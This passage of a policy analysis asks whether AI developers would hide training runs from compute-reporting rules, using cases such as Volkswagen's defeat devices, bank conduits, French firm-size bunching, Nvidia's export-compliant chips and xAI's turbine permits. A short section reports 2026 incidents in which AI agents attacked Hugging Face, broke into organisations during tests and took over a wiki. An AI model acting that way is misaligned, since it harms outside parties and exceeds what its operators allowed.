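| Gain | Operating in cities without a permit | Selling cars that could not lawfully be sold | Avoiding paperwork, publicity or a delay |
| Insiders | At least 50 | At least several dozen by 2015 | Perhaps 20 in the plan and 100 able to discover it |
| Could outsiders test the product? | They could see cancelled rides but not the cause | Yes, on the road | They could test the model but not measure its training compute |
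| Was the law clear? | Uber disputed which rules applied to it | Yes | Yes for a split run, less so for distillation and affiliates |
| Did the company need the regulator's approval? | Yes, though it started without it | Yes, every model year | No |

The main reason to expect less deception from AI developers is that they would gain less from it. To comply, Uber would have had to stay out of Portland until the city changed its rules, and Volkswagen would have had to sell a less attractive car or none. A developer that reports its training run can still sell the same model. Its gain from evading would approach Volkswagen's only if compliance delayed a release by several months, and current laws rarely cause such delays.

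A hidden training run would be harder to expose from outside. The road tests worked because the researchers could obtain ordinary cars and compare their results with the official ones. Portland likewise compared two types of inspection. A regulator checking a training run this way would need to compare the reported compute with billing records or chip logs, which normally only the developer and its suppliers hold. Testing the finished model would give at most a rough estimate of the compute used to train it.

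The two cases give mixed evidence on whether insiders would expose evasion. Uber's employees talked to a journalist, but no Volkswagen employee is publicly known to have told a regulator about the software before August 2015. If 20 people had known for nine years and each had had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that nobody would have reported it was only about 16%. With a yearly chance of 0.0245% per person, the highest rate Grimes derived, it would have been 96%. Volkswagen's history therefore fits the lower rate better, although one company is weak evidence and nobody has published a count of who knew in each year.

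Lawyers did not prevent either deception. Uber's legal department approved Greyball, and a Volkswagen lawyer's remarks prompted employees to delete evidence. An AI developer's compliance staff might refuse to file a false report, but these cases give little reason to rely on that.

Volkswagen cheated even though American regulations precisely defined the forbidden software and required the company to describe its emissions controls in each application for certification. Where the law on training compute is unclear, a developer may not need to lie, because it can argue openly that a student model or a sister company's work doesn't count.

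Requiring approval before sale matters more once an investigation begins. Volkswagen misled California officials for over a year, but it could not sell its next models without their consent, so the state could block those sales just by withholding a certificate. An AI developer could keep selling its model while it disputed a regulator's questions. The EU's AI Office could eventually restrict the model, but it would have to act against a product already in use.

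### Estimating the fraud that nobody discovers

Uber and Volkswagen may be unusual, because researchers can study only deceptions that were exposed. These two may have been exposed because many people knew about Greyball and anyone with the right equipment could test Volkswagen's cars. The cases also cannot show how many companies would deceive a regulator if they could. Uber's rival Lyft told Portland that it had never used software like Greyball, and the city found no evidence that it had.

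Extra scrutiny can reveal some hidden cases. After Volkswagen's admission, American regulators tested other companies' diesel vehicles more thoroughly, and Fiat Chrysler and Daimler later paid large settlements over similar allegations.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used a similar rise in scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. When the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, suspicion fell on all the clients of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for old problems, as did journalists and short sellers. The study compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. It counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, so the companies could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when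 the misconduct began.

The method assumes that before the scandal, Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed all of the fraud at those clients. If both assumptions hold, the share of fraud detected in normal times is the rate discovered at other companies divided by the rate discovered at former Andersen clients.

One measure was restatements, meaning corrections of past accounts, excluding clerical errors. The published totals imply that 51 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 other companies (4.9%) made them, so:

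share detected = 4.9% ÷ 14.4% ≈ 34%

The share was 29% for fraud that auditors exposed, based on only 21 cases. The study's best estimate, which combines the two measures, was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Two broader measures gave 47% for securities fraud lawsuits and 52% for SEC enforcement actions. Dyck and colleagues trusted these less because a new auditor would not necessarily uncover that kind of misconduct.

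The first assumption has good support. Andersen's clients showed no more sign of fraud than other companies between 1998 and 2000, and the difference in discovery rates largely disappeared in 2004 to 2006. The second is probably too strong, since some fraud must have escaped even the extra scrutiny, which would put the true share detected below 33%. The study also covers alleged rather than proven fraud, because companies settled the lawsuits before any court decided whether they had intended to deceive.

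A one-in-three chance of detection is close to the 30% assumed earlier for the EU. At one in three, the deterrence condition would require a loss at least three times the gain. But the one-in-three estimate concerns large listed companies, whose accounts auditors and investors examine every year. Nobody outside a developer examines its training compute that way, so the chance of detecting an undeclared run could be much lower.

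The estimate also affects how much can be inferred from the lack of any known case among AI developers. If developers had hidden five training runs, each with an independent one-in-three chance of discovery, the chance that none had been discovered would be about 13%. If they had hidden only one, the chance would be 67%. Both figures assume that enough time has passed for discovery, and would be higher otherwise. Greyball stayed secret for about three years and Volkswagen's software for nine, while California's law has applied only since January 2026.

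## Off-balance-sheet structures and firms that stay just under thresholds

Uber and Volkswagen broke rules and hid it. Other companies have rearranged their business so that a rule covers less of it, which is often lawful. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks moved loans into separate entities to reduce the capital they had to hold. Small companies have stayed just below size limits, and Nvidia redesigned chips to meet export limits. All of these companies exploited a gap between what a rule measured and what it was meant to control. Cluster thresholds have such a gap, and so do model thresholds for some techniques, though mostly not for splitting a training run among sites.

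### How banks reduced their capital requirements

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Under the international rules of the early 2000s, a bank needed about $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans.

Banks could lower this by setting up special-purpose vehicles called conduits, which bought loans and mortgage-backed securities. A conduit raised the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that it usually had to repay within 30 days. Its assets typically lasted three to five years, so it kept selling new paper to repay the old. The bank promised to pay investors if the conduit could not.

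The capital that American banks needed depended on the type of promise:

| Where the bank put $100 of loans | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the rules changed in 2004 | None |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, after the change | $0.80 |

A credit guarantee protected investors whatever happened to the loans, while a liquidity guarantee officially excluded loans in default. But banks defined default using slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers who had fallen behind, so investors could almost always get their money back before the exclusion applied. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) describe this as regulatory arbitrage, moving or relabelling an activity to put it under a lighter rule without changing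 its substance.

They also estimate what the lighter rule was worth. If shareholders expect an extra return of 5% a year for bearing risk, the full capital requirement on $1 billion of assets would cost:

$1 billion × 8% × 5% = $4 million a year

Judging by disclosures from two banks, the conduits earned only about $1 million in fees on that amount. With full capital, they would have lost $3 million a year. With a tenth of the capital, the cost of holding it would fall to $0.4 million and the bank would make a profit of $0.6 million.

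### Who bore the losses

Acharya and his co-authors collected reports on all 938 conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. In January 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of it, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%.

Several patterns suggest that capital rules were a main reason banks set up conduits. Banks with less shareholder money relative to total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more paper with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and their banks sponsored none. The American market stopped growing in late 2001, when accounting standard-setters began to review conduits, and grew again after regulators confirmed the lighter treatment in 2004. Other things also changed in those years, so the timing alone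 is weak evidence.

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage-backed securities. Investors feared similar assets and refused to buy new commercial paper. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December, and banks had to honour their guarantees.

By the end of 2008, no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted, and only 2.5% of all the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted. Acharya and colleagues had no data on the conduits' actual losses, so they assumed the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. On that assumption, the sponsoring banks, which had kept the risk, lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion.

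Some banks' guarantees were very large relative to their capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, would have used up 80% of its capital if it had held full capital against its conduits. The bank needed a rescue eight days after BNP Paribas's announcement.

The banks could do this without deceiving their regulators. A 2003 Moody's publication described the capital saving as a benefit of conduits, and American regulators made the exemption permanent in 2004.

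### Enron and the rules that followed

Enron used similar vehicles but misled investors about them. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave a vehicle off its balance sheet only if outsiders had invested their own money in it, normally an amount equal to at least 3% of its assets. One of Enron's vehicles, Chewco, did not meet this condition. Others, known as the Raptors, were supposed to cover Enron's losses if its investments fell in value, but their ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares.

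A committee of Enron's board reported in 2002 that the Raptors had let the company avoid recording almost $1 billion of losses. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, had made more than $30 million from partnerships that dealt with Enron, and later went to prison. Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, adding $628 million to its reported debt for 2000, and filed for bankruptcy within a month.

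A bank could get the lower capital requirement even if it showed a regulator its conduit contracts, whereas Enron's scheme worked only while investors believed someone else had taken on the risk. An AI developer that openly trained in three small data centres to stay below a cluster threshold would resemble the banks. One that described its affiliates as independent while they secretly shared a model's weights would be closer to Enron.

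Congress responded to Enron in 2002 by requiring companies to disclose important off-balance-sheet arrangements. The next year, accounting standard-setters adopted a rule that assigned each vehicle to whoever would bear most of its expected losses, meaning the average loss predicted based on past experience. Under that rule, many banks would have had to put their conduits back on their balance sheets.

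Banks soon found a way around the new rule. If past defaults predicted a loss of $1 million on a conduit with $1 billion of assets, the bank could sell an outside investor a note that absorbed the first $1 million of losses. The investor then bore most of the expected loss, even though the bank still guaranteed nearly everything else. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that such notes covered only about 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

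Stronger rules came after the financial crisis. Since 2010, American accounting rules have required a company to include a vehicle on its balance sheet if it controls the vehicle's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it. Regulators ended the 2004 capital exemption the same year, more than eight years after Enron's collapse. International rules later limited a bank's total exposure, including many of its guarantees, relative to its capital. Companies can still keep some vehicles off their balance sheets, as Meta does with the one for its Hyperion data centre.

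### French firms at 50 employees

If a duty applies only to firms above a certain size, some firms may stay just below it. Economists look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just under the threshold, and use it to estimate how much firms will give up to avoid the duty.

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then share profits with its staff and set up a works council to represent them. French tax returns show a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

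*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws by fitting a model to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The model compares the size that firms of different productivity would reach with and without the rules. The paper estimates that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and cost society 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

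But many of the firms that reported 49 employees may have been larger. When Askenazy, Breda and colleagues counted employees from social security records, which are much harder to falsify, the spike at 49 disappeared (*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, 2022).

They then compared each firm's declared size with the size they had calculated under the same definition. About half of firms below the threshold declared too few employees, but the share jumped to about 70% among those with 50. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which put their declared size at 49. Careless counting would not produce that pattern, though it was also common, since only 10% to 20% of firms declared the number the researchers calculated.

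Understating headcount seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49 employees. The legal duty depended on a different, more complicated count, which workers and unions could not check. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that firms faced almost no penalty for a false declaration. They also argue that the rules may cost less than earlier studies estimated, because those studies assumed that every firm above the threshold obeyed them.

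Training compute has some of the same weaknesses as the French employee count. It is a private figure with a complicated definition, and outsiders usually see only what the company declares. Researchers could expose the French pattern because the state already held payroll records for every firm. Cloud billing records might expose a similar pattern in compute, but no regulator routinely receives them. However, a large developer risks a much heavier penalty than a French firm with 55 employees.

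### American limits for listed companies and mergers

From 2004, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on financial controls applied in full to American listed companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Regulators repeatedly postponed the rules for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls.

A company near the limit could easily move below it. If outsiders held 8 million shares at $10 each, their holding would be worth $80 million. Buying back 600,000 of those shares for $6 million would reduce it to $74 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that exempt companies paid out more cash and invested less than comparable companies. The exempt companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings,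 both of which can hold down a share price.

Mergers provide evidence of what happens when a government raises a threshold. American companies must notify the authorities of a large merger and then wait before completing it. In 2001, the government raised the minimum size for notification from about $10 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. He also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers, because the authorities would be more likely to object when competitors merge.

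Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the newly exempt deals but not among the larger ones. Companies had apparently avoided some mergers because they expected the authorities to examine them. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study showed an increase in mergers but not harm to competition.

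Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) studied bunching, which Wollmann did not, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*. They found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification limits. These deals more often used contract terms that made it easier to assign a low price. With a $50 million limit, for example, a buyer might pay $48 million for a company and offer its managers generous jobs after the sale. Profit margins and product prices rose after such deals, which partly answers Stapp's objection.

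Companies also disclosed less about small deals after 2001. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that deals with unpublished prices increased by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Publishing the price of an exempt deal could alert the authorities to it. A compute threshold might discourage developers just below it from publishing their compute, even though publishing it would be legal.

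A threshold can also miss important cases when nobody is trying to avoid it. Some merger reporting rules depend on the book value of the target's assets, which leaves out most patents, software and other intangible assets developed in-house. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result. A threshold based on training compute similarly leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

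### Chips designed to meet an export limit

Nvidia's response to American export rules is the closest hardware case. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits. One was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The other was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For Nvidia's A100:

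312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800.

The slower connections hampered training across many chips but did not prevent it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

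The United States revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough for the restrictions to apply. Both the A800, which scored 4,992, and the H800, which scored about 15,800, exceeded that threshold. The revision also limited how much processing power a smaller chip could have for its size. Officials wanted to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several weaker ones, a problem much like splitting a cluster.

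Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI work, she would control it the next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

Nvidia sold these chips openly and broke no rule by designing them. It had a strong incentive to design them, because China and the other affected countries had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. A developer facing a compute reporting rule has much less to gain from staying under the threshold.

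### Whether compute thresholds invite the same behaviour

Arbitrage was attractive in these cases because a small change brought a company under a lighter rule and regulators took a long time to respond. Compute thresholds share some of these features:

| What makes arbitrage attractive | Model threshold | Cluster threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp limit | Yes, though the EU can also designate models below it | Yes |
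| A large duty above the limit | Not usually, because current laws mainly require documents and tests | Not under the former US order, which required reports |
| Cheap relabelling | Not for a split run, but possible with distillation, affiliates or more computation per answer | Yes, if the developer can use several smaller sites |
| Slow revision | Yes in the American states; potentially faster in the EU | Unknown, because none of the laws discussed here has one |

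The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 depended on which building held the chips, so it had the same weakness as the capital rules, which depended on what entity held a loan.

A model threshold is more like a capital rule that counts every loan a bank guarantees, including those off its balance sheet. Spain and Portugal had such a rule, and their banks did not set up conduits.

No one seems to have studied bunching among AI models, and such a study would be difficult. Developers below the threshold normally report nothing, so a regulator would lack the figures needed to look for a spike. There are also too few models. If five would normally fall just below the threshold, a 40% excess like the one in mergers would mean seven, and chance alone would produce seven or more about a quarter of the time.

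The largest developers would rarely find it worthwhile to shrink their best models below a threshold. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP would need to cut its compute by about 5% to avoid the American laws. This would raise the model's error by less than 1%, according to the formula Pistillo and Villalobos used for fine-tuning. But a developer that planned to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need to cut its compute by 80%, which would raise the error by about 27%.

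In this respect, leading developers are more like large banks than like French firms with 49 employees. Large banks could not escape capital rules by shrinking, so they changed how much of their lending counted. A developer could similarly argue that a teacher model's compute or an affiliate's work does not count. But banks saved money on every loan they moved, because the capital requirement rose with the amount of lending. Compute duties mostly depend on whether a model is above the threshold, so a developer that reduced its counted compute from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have the same duties.

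Large developers could still keep their smaller models below a threshold, since it applies to each model separately. Merger notification thresholds similarly apply to each deal separately. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose ten years of acquisitions, and found that they had made hundreds without having to notify anyone. But a developer that already has a regulated model would save little by keeping another one below the threshold. The saving might influence a decision about a model already close to the threshold, but it would not justify making the model much worse.

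Lowering a threshold would leave less room for important cases just below it. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports an estimate that requiring notice of every merger between American dialysis providers from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought benefits of about $2 billion. Lower compute thresholds would not necessarily bring such a return, because the dialysis estimate assumes that the authorities, who already knew how to recognise a harmful merger, would have acted on the notices.

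## How AI firms have treated the rules they already face

AI developers have a short regulatory record, but it is more direct evidence than the conduct of banks or carmakers. It consists mostly of late documents, slow disclosures and open disputes over what a rule covers. The case closest to an established breach involves building permits rather than AI models.

### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI, powered its data centres with trailer-mounted gas turbines. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, it ran up to 35 turbines at its first site, in Memphis, Tennessee, and the civil rights organisation NAACP said they lacked permits. Local health officials had considered permits unnecessary for turbines that stayed in one place for less than a year. The company later removed 20 turbines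 and obtained permits for the other 15.

xAI then took a similar approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to the NAACP's complaint, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the site had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. In July 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote that it considered the turbines "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. Each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

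The exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 12 months. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that MDEQ gave some of them another five months because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, were late. By then the company was using 69 temporary turbines.

Federal agencies took opposing sides. The Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that such turbines were not exempt, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone footage showed turbines still running in Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, which sued in April. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the US military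 uses a version of xAI's Grok model.

Judge Debra Brown refused that request on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She accepted that MDEQ had told the company it was exempt, but held that the court did not have to follow the agency's interpretation, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. MDEQ replied that the order does not bind it, because it is not a party to the case.

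The 30 October ruling, the latest on Earthjustice's case page, lets the lawsuit proceed but does not decide whether xAI is liable. The judge had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to halt the turbines. So far, xAI has relied on an exemption that its state regulator approved but that a federal judge has found does not apply.

The possible penalty is small compared with the project. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. If a court counted one violation a day from 1 August 2025, when installation began, to the October ruling, the maximum would be:

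455 days × $124,400 ≈ $57 million

That is about 0.3% of the $20 billion that xAI has said it will invest in Southaven, and less than the $83 million that a month's lead was worth to the developer in the earlier example, although the penalty could be higher if a court counted several violations a day. The turbines supplied power months before the company had a permit for a permanent plant. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026), the company has agreed with MDEQ to remove them by July 2027, almost two years after the first ones arrived.

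### Building before the permits arrived

A less publicised dispute is closer to a proven breach. Mississippi requires builders to get a permit before construction, to keep rain from washing debris and chemicals into rivers. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that a SpaceXAI subsidiary had asked for such permits earlier in 2026. At a meeting in July, staff from the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality realised that the company had already started work, affecting about 30 acres. They visited the site the next day and confirmed it.

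The agency sent two notices of violation in August. SpaceXAI told investors in October that it was cooperating and discussing a settlement, and that penalties could reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that equals 244 days of violations, added up across the sites. Mississippi's fines have usually been much smaller. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI hit with multi-million dollar fine* lists two earlier fines, of $4,200 and $10,200, for building without these permits.

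These accounts contain no sign that the company disguised the work. But MDEQ's inspectors thought construction at one property had begun around the start of 2026, so the agency apparently took about six months to notice it, even though it was visible from the road.

### The allegation against OpenAI under SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

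The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said the model had not shown this ability in tests. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks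 for completing tasks independently.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced any action since, so the claim remains an allegation.

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. OpenAI could therefore probably have avoided the dispute easily by rewriting the disputed sentence before the release. That makes it less likely that OpenAI deliberately planned to evade the law, but it does not settle whether the company followed its framework.

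The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published the framework and the model's risk level. A developer that hid a training run would publish no risk level or safety report for that model, so a watchdog would have nothing to compare with the framework.

### Late and missing documents

Developers have often released models without first publishing a model card or system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

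These delays broke no law, since SB 53 took effect only in 2026. But Google and OpenAI each justified the lack of a document by arguing that its model belonged to a category that did not need one. A company could use the same argument to avoid compute reporting where the law is unclear, as it is for distilled models and affiliates.

Missing documents were one reason the European Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published the exact date, but Mätzler's date of 24 August fits the other evidence. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had received the requests. Mondaq may have taken its date from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive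 vice-president for technology, published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Accounts also differ on how many companies had failed to publish the required summary of their training data. Mondaq's figure is more than 30, but the number is probably closer to 20. A Commission spokesman gave the higher figure as the total for both copyright and safety, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen later put the numbers at about 20 for copyright and training data and about 10 for safety, in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

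Some of these companies may not have been breaking the law. Providers that released a model in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. Other companies may believe their model is not general-purpose. But Mondaq reports that the companies had also stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks on compliance, which suggests at least some were in no hurry to deal with the regulator.

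Virkkunen confirmed in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean the Commission has found a breach. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the spokesman called them "simple requests for information".

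Anyone can check whether a company has published a training-data summary, but compute notifications are private. Companies send them to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says ensures confidentiality. If a company submitted a notification late, or argued that its model was below the threshold, the public would normally find out only if the company or the Commission announced it. The absence of publicly known violations is therefore weak evidence that every company has notified on time.

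### How quickly companies disclosed the 2026 incidents

Several AI systems attacked or misused outside computers in 2026, and these incidents give some evidence of how quickly developers admit to problems. The deadlines in the reporting laws generally run from when a company discovers an incident. That date is often unknown, so a long gap between an incident and its report does not by itself prove that the report was late.

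OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune. OpenAI then disclosed its role to the public and the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable under the AI Act, but doubt that every similar one would be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, 2026).

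Anthropic announced its own models' break-ins on 30 July. They happened during tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest incident went unannounced for up to four months. OpenAI took less time, but the victim in its case had already made the attack public.

OpenAI disclosed another incident more slowly. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with their own messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report, but did not confirm when the report arrived or which provision it came under.

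Hennis doubts that the law required the report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, among other things, and an abandoned website full of chatter does not obviously qualify. If Hennis is right, OpenAI told the regulator more than it had to, though it was slow to tell the public. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, makes such reports easier by stating that filing one "is not an admission of wrongdoing". No comparable statement appears to protect a developer that is late to notify the regulator of a model, so such a developer may have more reason to stay silent.

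### What the record can show about hiding a run

| Conduct | Legal status | How outsiders could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Running turbines without air permits | Judge rejected the exemption; no final finding on liability | Turbines visible from the air |
| Building without stormwater permits | Regulator found violations; settlement talks under way | A meeting, then a site visit |
| Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards | Allegation, which OpenAI disputes | OpenAI's own published documents |
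| Publishing model cards late | Broke no reporting law in 2025 | Model available without its card |
| Not publishing training-data summaries | Commission has asked for information | Summary missing from public view |
| Attacking or misusing outside systems | Disclosed by the companies | Victims' records |

In every case, outsiders could see some sign of the problem. A split training run has no smoke, victim or missing public page to draw attention to it, so these examples, like Uber's and Volkswagen's, provide little evidence of how often companies hide things successfully.

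The xAI and OpenAI cases mainly show how developers behave when a rule is unclear or slows them down. xAI started using its turbines and construction sites before it had the permits, and OpenAI defended a narrow reading of its own framework. Both companies argued their positions openly or negotiated with the regulator, and a company that is aggressive in a legal dispute may still refuse to file a false report.

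A calculation with made-up numbers shows how far this evidence should change anyone's mind. Suppose that 10% of large developers would be willing to hide a run, that 90% of those would also get into public disputes like these, and that 60% of the other developers would too. The chance that a developer with such a dispute would hide a run is:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%

The dispute raises the estimate only from 10% to 14%, because companies in fast-growing industries, including honest ones, often argue with regulators about permits and definitions.

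The replies to the Commission's August requests could provide more direct evidence. A company that gave a false answer about its models would have shown it was willing to deceive a regulator, even if the answer had nothing to do with compute. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any replies.
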